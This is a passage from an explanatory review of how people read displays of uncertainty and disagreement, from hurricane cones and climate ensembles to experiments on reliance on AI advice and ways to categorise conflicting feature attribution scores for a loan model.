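People who saw 22 lines were better at picking the overall shape of the distribution than people who saw bands. For evenly spread projections, their estimated chance of a correct answer was 64 percentage points higher than with the double band, though the groups were small and the plausible range is 43 to 81 points. People who saw bands were more likely to assume that most models lay near the middle. People who saw nine lines also generally did better than those who saw bands, but 22 lines showed clusters or an even spread better than nine did.

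The answer format may have helped the people who saw lines, because each answer option was also a drawing of separate lines. Zou and colleagues therefore also asked about 2099 alone, with dots as the answer options. The 22-line display kept its advantage in some comparisons, but several others were inconclusive. Participants made no decisions based on the projections, so the experiment didn't test whether what they saw would have helped them plan better.

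Even so, it somewhat supports the worry that readers who saw only a range for debt ratio in the loan example would assume that most methods scored it near the middle. Plotting the five scores as dots would show readers the gap in the middle.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 796. They varied the thickness or darkness of the nine lines to emphasise projections close to many others and make isolated ones less visible. This did not make people worse at recognising the overall shape, but very faint lines led them to see a narrower range of possible outcomes. A tool that fades the methods with unusual scores could therefore make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

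### Hurricane cones and tracks

The US National Hurricane Center shows a storm's forecast path as a cone that widens with time. The widening represents growing uncertainty about where the storm's centre will go, not the storm's size. The main alternative is to draw a sample of possible tracks, which spread out as the forecast becomes less certain.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested the two displays on 179 students at the University of Utah. The students saw an oil rig on the map, assumed the storm would reach it, and judged how large or strong the storm would be when it arrived. Neither display contained information about changes in the storm's size or strength.

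Afterwards, 70% of the students who had seen a cone said it showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of those who had seen tracks. The cone also led to higher estimates of wind speed at the centre. But the tracks also misled students, who gave lower wind speeds for rigs farther from the centre, where the tracks were sparse. This effect was stronger than with the cone. The students seem to have taken a lower chance of a hit as a sign of a weaker storm, although the instructions told them to assume a hit.

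Showing separate tracks also led people to give too much weight to a single track. In a follow-up, 43 students saw two rigs and judged which would suffer more damage. The correct choice was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. When that rig lay on a track, students chose the farther one in only 12 of 688 trials. When the farther rig lay on a track, they chose it in 304 of 688. The tracks are only a sample of possible paths, so a rig on a track is not in special danger. The bias remained when another 35 students could also answer that the damage would be equal. In trials where the farther rig lay on a track and these students picked a rig, they picked the farther one 238 times out of 420.

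People who saw several explanations of a credit score also stuck with the one they found intuitive. Readers may therefore give a separate column of attribution scores as much undue weight as a separate forecast track.

Moving displays may reduce the problem because no single track stays on the screen. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg tested animated tracks in four experiments with non-experts. Compared with the cone, the animation made a larger area seem at risk. When deciding whether to evacuate particular places, people recognised more of the danger away from the centre, and their choices changed more gradually from leaving to staying. That seems closer to the real risk, which doesn't stop at the edge of a cone. But a more gradual sense of risk could also persuade some people near the centre to stay, so an emergency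 manager might not want it.

Understanding a display better doesn't necessarily change what people do. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026) describes a survey of people in Florida and Georgia, who saw either the traditional hurricane cone or a newer version that also marks inland watches and warnings. The newer version helped people identify areas under a watch, but not those under a warning. It didn't change how much risk they perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves.

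### Words, numbers and decisions

A reader who skips the IPCC's definition of "likely" has only the everyday meaning to go by. In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research showing that people interpret vague expressions of uncertainty differently, and a 2022 review by Ripberger and colleagues that found strong evidence for giving a number along with the words. For IPCC findings, that would mean printing "likely (at least 66%)" each time rather than relying on a table of definitions.

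Adding numbers to a forecast doesn't always make it easier to understand. Eicher and colleagues showed 1,058 Florida residents either the usual forecast cone or one of four new graphics, which added the chance that a storm would come ashore in each region and how strong it could be. There were few significant differences between the groups, but people who saw the cone rated their own understanding at 3.98 out of 5, significantly higher than the ratings of 3.60 to 3.68 from people who saw three of the new graphics. After the team revised the graphics, people understood some parts of the forecast better. Nearly 90% of people said they wanted at least some percentages in their weather forecasts.

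The best evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions comes from simpler displays. Eicher and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) about treating icy roads, in which uncertainty information improved people's decisions overall and increased their trust in the forecast. They also describe work by Durbach and Stewart (2011), who found that full probability distributions tended to overload people and led to poor decisions. People decided better when shown only a few points, such as a low, middle and high value.

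A builder could summarise debt ratio in the same way, giving the lowest, middle and highest of the five scores as −.20, .22 and .30. The officer could read this quickly and would see that the methods disagree on the sign. But she couldn't tell that two of the five methods count debt in the applicant's favour, because a single outlier at −.20 would produce the same three numbers.

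## Experiments on disagreement shown in AI advice and explanations

Most experiments on forecasts and human advisers measured people's preferences or how well they read a display. Several experiments on AI advice instead scored people's decisions against a known right answer. The AI was sometimes wrong, and the researchers varied whether people could see signs of disagreement. The results are therefore evidence about appropriate reliance, meaning following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

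The disagreements in these experiments were between predictions, data sources or written explanations, rather than between attribution methods applied to one model. The experiments are still the closest evidence on what a loan officer might do with conflicting columns of attribution scores.

### Agreement read as confirmation

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had bought or evaluated used cars, but none did so professionally. Each person judged 16 online listings that included photographs and technical specifications. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

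The AI, the language model GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times, from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. The assessment from both together served as its advice. Half of the participants saw only that advice, and the other half also saw the two partial assessments. Some people in each half also read short explanations.

The partial verdicts agreed on half of the listings and conflicted on the other half. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time in each half. People therefore had no reason to trust the advice more when the verdicts agreed.

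| Partial verdicts | Shown to participants | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agree | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflict | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflict | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Participants treated agreement between the partial verdicts as confirmation. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often, but they overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5% when they couldn't see the verdicts. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

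Accuracy still rose on the listings where the verdicts agreed. If the advice is right with probability p, the change in accuracy is

p × (change in following correct advice) − (1 − p) × (change in following wrong advice).

The net gain was .75 × 9.2 − .25 × 12.5 = 3.8 percentage points. People gained because they deferred more to an AI that was usually right, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes. With the same changes in behaviour, the gain would vanish if the AI were right about 58% of the time, and below that people's decisions would get worse.

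Participants would have been right more often if they had never overridden the AI, whose advice was correct 75% of the time. The group with the least information was right 61.8% of the time, and the group with the most was right 66.9% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to cause an error as to fix one.

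The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because they come from only eight listings of each kind. Across all listings, showing the partial verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. There is much stronger evidence that agreement changed how often people followed the advice.

Explanations had a similar effect. They raised accuracy by 2.9 points, mainly because people followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time with explanations, compared with 69.9% without). People overrode wrong advice about as often either way.

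The partial verdicts also came from the same language model, which could have made the same mistake twice. Budescu and Yu had found that people don't become less confident when human advisers rely on correlated evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated sources that relied on each other as if each had reached its view separately. They did so even when the researchers had told them to disregard support that wasn't independent. Warning people that several attribution methods are closely related may therefore not stop them from treating agreement between those methods as independent confirmation.

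Agreement from an AI system can also reinforce a person's mistake. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams, and each team picked two AI systems as teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time.

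Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which may be a little harsh. A trivia question has so many possible answers that two independent players would rarely give the same wrong one, so a match is normally good evidence that the answer is right. But the question writers had tried to write questions that were hard for both people and AI, and a misleading clue could have led both to the same wrong answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's stated confidence did about as well as chance.

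An officer who sees that all five attribution methods in the loan example rank missed payments first may also feel surer that the denial is right. But methods can agree even when the model relies on the wrong thing, as with the background noise in the poultry recordings. A consensus display seems especially likely to cause this mistake because it shows the officer only where the methods agree.

### Conflicting predictions make people follow advice less

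Disagreement had a clear effect when it came from a second model. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. The fake ones came from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Participants saw a model's prediction for each review, and most also saw an explanation, in which the researchers highlighted the words that LIME identified as most important.

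One group saw a model's prediction and the words that supported it. A second group also saw another model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that one. The first version of *Dissenting Explanations* reports that overreliance, the share of wrong predictions that people followed, was 60.6% in the first group and 49.1% in the second. Accuracy was 59.3% and 57.6% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

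Reingold and colleagues conclude that opposing explanations reduce overreliance without reducing accuracy, and suggest they may help people calibrate their trust. The figures can also be read less favourably. The model was right on 12 of the 20 reviews, so accuracy is .6 times the share of correct predictions that people followed, plus .4 times the share of wrong ones they rejected. Solving for the unreported share gives the middle column of the next table.

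| Participants saw | Followed correct predictions | Followed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 73% | 61% |
| Opposing explanation as well | 62% | 49% |

People who saw the opposing explanation followed the model less, and the drop was about the same whether the model was right or wrong. The losses roughly cancelled the gains, so accuracy barely changed. The two models disagreed on all 20 reviews, so their disagreement couldn't help people tell the model's mistakes from its correct predictions.

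Another 45 people judged the same reviews with no AI help, and they were right 61% of the time. People who saw opposing explanations agreed with the model about as often as this group, who never saw its predictions. They seem to have mostly gone back to their own judgement. One participant said they consulted the AI briefly and then decided from the details in the review. This did little harm to accuracy here, because people and the model were about equally accurate on these reviews. It would do more harm with a model that was usually more accurate than its users.

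In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found the same pattern with second opinions. In their first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw the answer of another person, who had judged the reviews without AI. The researchers picked these people so that their answers matched the AI's on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

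All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance, and the reduction was larger when the peers rarely agreed with the AI than when they usually did. But participants also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. They took longer to decide and became more confident in the decisions they got right.

Many of the disagreements occurred when the AI was right. Someone who agrees with the AI on 30% of 20 reviews disagrees with it on 14. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so it was right in at least nine of those disagreements. Such a person can be right on at most 11 reviews: the six where they agree with the AI and the five where it is wrong. Participants therefore relied less on an AI that was 75% accurate because people who were at most 55% accurate disagreed with it.

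A similar experiment with 516 people gave much the same results whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers than comparable people without the option, and they didn't reject more correct ones. This held only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The result still gives some support for showing rival scores only when people click a button, rather than all the time.

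### How much disagreement a panel shows

With only two advisers, people see either full agreement or an even split. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used larger panels to compare degrees of disagreement. In their main experiment, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. Each person answered 50 questions alone, then revised each answer after seeing advice from one, three or five models. The models were decision trees, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 questions. A language model turned each tree's top three SHAP features into a short written explanation.

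The table shows how often people switched when the advice, or the majority of the panel, contradicted their own first answer.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Much of this is sensible. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time, the models are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the majority leads by d models, the odds that it is right are (.7/.3)^d. A 5–0 majority is right 98.6% of the time, a 4–1 majority 92.7%, and a 3–2 majority 70%, the same as a single model.

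Yet people switched less often for a three-to-two majority than for a single model. This may have been a mistake or reasonable caution. The trees were not independent, because they came from one random forest and shared training data. They probably split on the harder questions, where a majority of three was probably right less than 70% of the time. People's accuracy rose after a four-to-one split on all three tasks, but a three-to-two split didn't change it significantly on any of them. On the income and reoffending tasks, the three-to-two split also left people less confident than they had been before the advice.

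Unanimous panels were highly accurate, so following them usually helped. But when all three models were wrong on the income task, people whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one model disagreed with the other two. Tsuchiya and Baba take this as evidence that a single dissent reduces the pressure to conform, and recommend showing minority views.

The dissent also made people less likely to correct their mistakes. Those whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct answer 90% of the time when the panel unanimously gave it, but only 46% of the time when a majority of two did. People switched to the panel's wrong answers nearly as often, 79% of the time when it was unanimous and 40% when it was split. On the other two tasks, they sometimes switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Few unanimous panels were wrong, so these figures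 are rough.

Advice from more models did not steadily improve decisions. Advice from three models instead of one raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7% and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%, but made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task. When another 88 people got advice from three models with names, faces and a conversational tone, their accuracy and reliance were much the same as with plain models.

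### Conflict between reasons

When two models make opposite predictions, the user knows that one of them is wrong. Attribution methods instead disagree about the reasons for a single prediction, so the officer in the loan example sees one recommendation to deny, even if the columns differ on debt ratio.

One group in the hotel study was closer to this situation. These participants saw one model's prediction, with the words supporting it and the words opposing it both highlighted. Their overreliance was 59.5%, almost the same as the 60.6% for people who saw only the supporting words. Contrary evidence seems to have had little effect when people saw it with a prediction that already took it into account.

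The contrast suggests that much of the opposing explanation's effect came from the opposing prediction. Reingold and colleagues can't separate the two, because no group saw a second model's prediction without its explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite the hotel study as showing that adding each model's attributions to a notice of disagreement could increase overreliance, but the latest version of the hotel study reports no such test. It is therefore still unclear whether a builder should show the conflicting scores or only a notice that the methods conflict.

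In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed contradictory explanations to people judging whether claims about COVID-19 were misinformation. One type of explanation dealt with a claim's wording, and another with its social context, such as who had shared it. For example, a claim's emotional wording might suggest manipulation, while shares by trusted health forums might suggest that it was true.

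People were more accurate when both explanations pointed to the same conclusion than when they saw either one alone. When the explanations conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. A second study, which added political claims, again found that agreeing explanations helped.

Conflicting explanations didn't help, which is roughly what one would expect if people trusted both equally, because the two would cancel out. But some participants said they used the conflict to support what they already believed, while others said they examined both explanations and looked for more evidence. Gong and colleagues also found that the order of the explanations affected accuracy for claims about COVID-19, but not for political claims. Order could also matter in a tool that shows attribution methods side by side, since one of them has to come first.

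Conflict did help people spot errors in one experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced people's reliance on language models specifically when the answers were wrong. This may be because readers need no technical knowledge to see that an explanation that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. An officer who sees .25 in one column and −.20 in another can't conclude that either score is wrong, because both may be correct answers to different questions.

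### Why the results differ

Visible conflict reduced reliance in some of these experiments and did nothing in others. The table compares them.

| Experiment | What disagreed | Link between conflict and error | Effect of visible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Verdicts from photographs and specifications | None, by design | No change |
| Reingold and colleagues | Two models' predictions | None, as every review had a conflict | People followed the advice less, right or wrong |
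| Lu and colleagues | An AI and a second opinion | Weak for peers who rarely agreed with the AI | People followed the advice less, right or wrong |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Predictions of three or five models | Unanimous panels were more accurate | People followed the majority less, right or wrong |
| Gong and colleagues | Two explanations of one claim | One explanation pointed the wrong way | No better than no explanation |

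People's response to disagreement seems to depend heavily on its source. A second model or person offers a rival answer that the user can adopt. The used-car display showed partial verdicts alongside a final one that appeared to have already resolved the conflict, and people acted as if it had. Most attribution tools resemble the used-car display because the model's recommendation stays the same whatever the attribution scores are.

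Participants may also have seen the used-car conflicts as routine. The photo-based verdict was usually that the price was reasonable, so a participant who noticed this had little reason to worry when the specifications suggested otherwise. People could likewise come to see disagreement between attribution methods as routine if one method nearly always gave debt ratio a different sign from the others.

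It also matters whether conflict predicts error. Mishra and colleagues deliberately removed any such link, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the conflict. Their experiment shows that people overvalue uninformative agreement, but it can't show whether they would make good use of conflict that predicted error. Silva found that models performed worse on the cases where attribution methods disagreed most, which suggests that conflict could sometimes predict error.

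Even when disagreement between attribution methods signals that a model is less accurate, it doesn't by itself justify overriding the model. Suppose a lender's model is right 90% of the time when the methods agree and 70% when they disagree, and an officer on her own is right 65% of the time. If she has no other information, she should follow the model in both cases. The warning is useful because it shows her which applications to investigate further, for example by checking the applicant's records. Participants in these experiments had no further information to gather, so the best they could do with a warning was to trust the AI a little less.

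Nobody had explained to the used-car buyers what a conflict meant. Each partial explanation supported only its own verdict, and the researchers had kept any hint of conflict out of the overall explanation. The buyers also never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't find out from experience whether conflict was worth noticing.

Mishra and colleagues propose telling users how conflict relates to the system's reliability, explaining why the verdicts conflict, and showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict. None of these proposals has yet been tested in their setting. The third would remove the false reassurance that comes from visible agreement. The effect might not last, because officers who learned that the tool shows separate scores only when methods conflict could take a single column as a sign that the methods agreed.

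Deferring to the AI can help or harm decisions, depending on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Deferring more raised accuracy on used cars because the AI was better than the participants, whereas deferring less made little difference on hotel reviews because people and the model were about equally accurate. To predict the effect of a display, a lender therefore needs to know the accuracy of both the model and the officers working without it.

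### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments compared an average, a consensus display and a side-by-side display of attributions for the same model, so their results can't be used to rank the three. The used-car study comes closest. Its final verdict, which combines several assessments and hides any conflict between them, resembles an ensemble attribution, and its partial verdicts resemble a side-by-side display. If people treat attributions similarly, separate columns would increase officers' trust when the methods agree and have little effect when they conflict.

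Loan officers may respond differently to conflicting attribution scores. The partial verdicts were in plain words, and everyone understood that they concerned the same question about the price. Attribution scores are numbers for several features at once, and the methods may not measure the same thing. An officer might find a reversed sign more alarming than two differing opinions about a car, or might not notice it among 25 scores. Also, most participants were members of the public making quick decisions online, whereas a loan officer uses the same tool for months and sees some of the results.

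The experiments also scored only the decision whether to accept the AI's answer. Loan officers also use attributions to decide what to tell the applicant. An officer could be right to follow a recommendation to deny the loan, but then wrongly advise the applicant to pay off debts that the model had counted in her favour. None of these experiments would have recorded that advice as an error.

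## Applying the climate map categories to attributions

None of the four displays shows whether a conflict is serious or trivial unless the loan officer reads the individual scores. The IPCC designed its advanced scheme to make this distinction on maps. A builder could use it for attributions by treating each method as a climate model and each feature as a place on the map.

### The loan example in three categories

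As on the maps, a robust signal requires at least 66% of the methods to pass the noise threshold and at least 80% of all the methods to agree on the sign. If only the first condition holds, the category is "conflicting signals". If the first condition fails, the category is "no robust signal".

The table applies these rules to the loan example with a noise threshold of .05. It is only an illustration, because the scores and threshold are invented and the IPCC chose its cut-offs for climate models.

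| Feature | Scores beyond .05 | Most common sign | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 of 5 | Positive, 5 of 5 | Robust, towards denial |
| Income | 5 of 5 | Negative, 5 of 5 | Robust, against denial |
| Debt ratio | 5 of 5 | Positive, 3 of 5 | Conflicting |
| Loan size | 2 of 5 | Positive, 5 of 5 | No robust signal |
| Account age | 0 of 5 | Positive, 3 of 5 | No robust signal |

With five methods, both cut-offs require four, because three out of five is only 60%. The test of signs is weak with so few methods, because at least four of five random signs would match 37.5% of the time. The noise threshold gives much more protection. If each method independently had a 10% chance of passing it by luck, at least four would pass about once in 2,000 cases.

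Rounding also matters with so few methods. Cimadevilla and Iturbide, in *Projected climate change signals and uncertainty under global warming levels*, provide working code for the IPCC's schemes. The code takes 80% of the number of models, rounds down, and requires more than that number to agree. For their 33 models, at least 27 must agree, the same as under an "at least 80%" rule. For five methods, the code would require all five to agree, while "at least 80%" would require only four.

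The next table compares the categories with the other displays. The partial order is the version that ranks only features with the same sign under every method.

| Feature | Five separate scores | Average | Partial order | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | .40, .35, .45, .30, .38 | .376 | Above income and loan size | Robust, towards denial |
| Income | −.20, −.15, −.10, −.26, −.12 | −.166 | Below missed payments | Robust, against denial |
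| Debt ratio | .25, .30, −.20, .22, −.15 | .084 | Left out | Conflicting |
| Loan size | .10, .03, .12, .02, .04 | .062 | Below missed payments | No robust signal |
| Account age | .02, −.02, .01, .04, −.02 | .006 | Left out | No robust signal |

The average makes debt ratio and loan size look like similar minor reasons for the denial. The partial order leaves out both debt ratio and account age because their signs vary, although only debt ratio has scores large enough to matter. The categories separate debt ratio from both loan size and account age, and they replace 25 numbers with five labels. An officer would know that she should investigate debt ratio and can probably ignore account age.

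The categories lose some information that the other displays keep. They don't show that missed payments outrank income, or that method 3 ranks loan size third. The IPCC's maps use colour to show the size of the average change, even under the lines. A builder could similarly print the averages for the two robust features, but not for debt ratio.

The label "no robust signal" can also hide a conflict, as it can on the IPCC's maps. If methods 4 and 5 had scored debt ratio at .04 and −.04, only three methods would have passed the threshold. Debt ratio would then have had the same label as account age, even though two methods scored it at .25 and .30 and another scored it at −.20.

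### Estimating the noise threshold

The categories in the loan example stay the same for any threshold from .03 to just under .12. Below .03, loan size becomes a robust reason for the denial, and below .02, account age becomes a conflict. At .12, income loses its robust signal. Real scores may not leave such a wide margin, so the builder needs a way to estimate the threshold.

Climate scientists estimate natural variability from simulations of the pre-industrial climate, in which changes arise only by chance. The closest equivalent for attributions is to rerun a method on the same model and applicant with the same settings, changing only the random sample.

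Suppose 20 runs of KernelSHAP give scores for one feature with a standard deviation of .03. If the errors are normally distributed, 90% of runs fall within 1.645 × .03 = .049 of the exact score. A score between −.049 and .049 from a single run could therefore easily be noise around zero. The IPCC's factor of √2 isn't needed here, because only one of the two numbers being compared is noisy.

A builder should estimate a separate threshold for each attribution method, as the IPCC does for each climate model. The methods then don't need a common scale, as they would if their scores were averaged, because the categories depend only on each score's sign and whether it passes its own method's threshold.

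However, more computing reduces sampling noise. If the builder averaged the 20 runs, the standard deviation would fall to .03/√20 = .007 and the threshold to about .011. If all five methods had that threshold, loan size would be classed as robust and account age as a conflict. The plain gradient uses no random samples, so its threshold would be zero. A lender who spent more on computing would therefore report more conflicts about features that hardly matter.

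Climate scientists have less of this problem, because planners will experience the climate's natural variability however many simulations anyone runs. A builder does have it, and so also needs to decide the smallest contribution that matters to the lending decision, such as .05 in the probability of default, and use whichever limit is larger. Repeated runs can't determine that smallest contribution, because it depends on a judgement about lending.

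Another option is to retrain the model and see how much its attributions change. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using image networks that predict how authentic AI-generated pictures will look to people. They trained ten versions of each type of network and compared the heatmaps within and between types. Among the networks that predicted well without relying mainly on image quality, heatmaps were usually stable within a type but agreed only weakly between types.

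Comparing versions of one model type first showed how much variation to expect from retraining alone. But this variation can include real differences in how the retrained models work, as well as noise in the explanation of each one. A threshold based on it would suit a lender who wants explanations that will still hold after the next retraining. It could be too high for an officer explaining a decision that one model has already made.

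### Adding near-identical methods

Suppose the builder adds two methods that give almost the same scores as method 3. The average score for debt ratio becomes nearly zero, but none of the five categories changes. The majority on debt ratio does change, because three of the original five methods gave it a positive sign and four of the seven now give it a negative one. A display that printed the majority's direction next to "conflicting" would therefore switch from positive to negative because of two methods that added no information.

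Adding near-identical methods can also change a feature's category. Suppose the original five methods all give income negative scores, and a new method gives it a score of .06. Five of the six methods (83%) agree, so income remains robust. If the builder adds a near-copy of the new method, only five of seven (71%) agree, and income becomes a conflict. Conversely, adding five copies of method 1 to the original five would make debt ratio a robust reason for the denial, because eight of the ten methods would agree.

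Someone building a display could easily include duplicate methods by accident. For example, Gradient times Input and LRP-z, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, can give identical scores, so a display with both could count one method twice.

The IPCC warns that related simulations showing no signal make it easier to overlook a real change. The same could happen with attributions. If three near-identical methods scored income close to zero, only five of eight methods (62.5%) would pass the threshold, and income would have no robust signal.

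This problem should be easier to fix for attribution methods than for climate models. A builder can sometimes prove that two methods are equivalent. She can also run all the methods on thousands of applicants to see which give nearly the same scores, then give each group of similar methods one vote. But if that leaves fewer than five votes, the 80% rule requires them all to agree.

### Conflicts that are not errors

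The larger difficulty is that attribution methods, unlike climate models, may measure different things. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (*Finding the right XAI method*, 2023) argue that methods built on different mathematical ideas would have different correct answers. They trained networks to identify which decade a map of annual temperatures came from. For a simulated map of 2068, LRP-z and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave opposite signs in some areas but shared some features in Australia and the Antarctic. The three-category scheme could label the disputed areas "conflicting", even though both methods may be right about the network.

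Giving every method the same baseline is part of the remedy. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that, even for a very simple model, attribution is ill-defined until someone chooses a baseline. A climate map also needs a reference period, but the IPCC uses the same one for every model on the map.

Even a shared baseline doesn't make all methods comparable. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. They calculated reference scores from the equations and needed a separate set for each of three families of methods. One family reports slopes, another multiplies slopes by the input, and the last measures contributions relative to a baseline that the user chooses.

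The families differed most sharply in the signs of their scores, which is a serious problem for the three-category scheme because it relies on signs. A builder who mixed the families could fill the display with conflicts even if every score were correct. Like a consensus display, the scheme should therefore include only methods that answer the officer's question.

Some conflicts disappear when the builder groups features, much as rainfall changes that aren't robust in single grid boxes can be robust for a whole region. For the model that uses x₁ but not its exact copy x₂, one value function gives scores of (1, 0) and the other gives (.5, .5). Both give the pair a total of 1, so the methods disagree only about how to divide the credit within the pair.

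Grouping can also hide what the officer needs to know. In the loan example, missed payments and debt ratio together score .65, .65, .25, .52 and .23. The group would be a robust reason for the denial, but the officer still couldn't tell the applicant whether her debts had counted against her.

### Checking methods against known answers

Climate scientists can compare their models with past observations, but nobody can observe the true attributions for a lender's model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world data, because a network may rely on shortcuts that nobody expects. It instead proposes an artificial test in which a network has to recognise simple shapes on busy backgrounds. The paper assumes that the network bases its answer on the shape, so a good heatmap should mark the shape.

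Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a test with known scores as well as known locations. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 points, and calculated an output for each map as

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function Cᵢ is made of straight segments and equals 0 when the temperature is normal. The points don't interact, so with a baseline of zero, the contribution of point i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the outputs for the remaining maps. The researchers then compared the known contributions with the scores that several attribution methods gave for the network.

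| Method | Average correlation with the known contributions |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input, occlusion, LRP-z | About .8 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | About 0 |

The gradient measures slopes, not contributions, so its result doesn't mean that it is wrong about the network. Slopes and contributions are almost unrelated in this test because temperatures are below normal about as often as above it. Mamalakis and colleagues say that the gradient may be suitable for measuring sensitivity. The test shows which methods measure contributions relative to zero, but not whether a user wants to know those contributions.

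The figure of .8 is also hard to interpret. Integrated Gradients and occlusion would both return Cᵢ(xᵢ), apart from small numerical errors, if they were applied to F itself, so most of their shortfall must come from differences between the network and F. *XAI-Units* argues that known answers from artificial data are trustworthy only for models built by hand, because a trained model may not have learned the intended rule.

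F also has no interactions, which are a major source of disagreement between methods, so the four best methods were almost certain to agree. Their success on F is weak evidence that they would work on a credit model in which income and debt interact.

Still, the test exposed a serious fault in another version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses only positive signals inside the network. It gave contributions the same sign as the prediction, even when their true sign was the opposite. In a credit display, such a method could show every feature as counting towards the denial. A later benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), tests signs with images that a network must classify by which type of frame covers more area, so one type counts towards the answer and the other counts against it.

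Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the truth about the data from the truth about the model. A model may have learned the wrong rule, and a good explanation should then describe that wrong rule. They define the true score of a part of the input by removing it:

true score = f(x) − f(x without that part).

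Nine widely used attribution methods showed significant limitations in tests on artificial images, tables and time series. The test data were designed so that removing a part doesn't create an unrealistic input.

This definition is closer to what a lender needs, but it is the same calculation as occlusion, so it also favours one kind of answer. Suppose again that a model adds .6 to its output if either of two records shows missed payments, and both do. Removing either record alone doesn't change the output, so this definition gives each a true score of 0. SHAP with a baseline of no missed payments gives each record .3. A benchmark that used this definition would mark SHAP as wrong, although the two records together raised the output by .6.

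The reference scores of Higgs and colleagues describe the physics rather than the network, so when a method's scores differ from them, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned something other than the physics. The gap could be largest where the network's forecasts were best, so a lender can't assume that an accurate model bases its forecasts on sensible reasons.

When the correct attribution is unknown, researchers can still test attribution methods for desirable properties. Bommer and colleagues scored nine methods on five properties, including faithfulness and whether the explanation changes when the network's weights are randomised. Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input and LRP-z did best on faithfulness, while the gradient and its variants did better on the randomisation test. Some other results depended on the type of network. Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z for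 their task, but suggested adding SmoothGrad to show other aspects of the network's decision.

A builder can use such tests to screen methods, much as some climate researchers drop models that can't reproduce past rainfall. She could build a credit model by hand, with realistic interactions and the baseline that the officer needs, and drop any method that gets the known signs wrong. But she has to choose what the scores should measure before she can write down the correct ones. She can therefore use the test to find faulty methods, but not to settle a conflict between methods that measure different things.

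### Existing displays of uncertain attributions

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, developed heatmaps that show which scores keep their sign when a network's weights vary. For each photograph, they randomly switched off parts of the network 100 times and calculated a heatmap each time with layer-wise relevance propagation. They displayed chosen percentiles of each pixel's scores. If a pixel's score is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in about 95% of the heatmaps.

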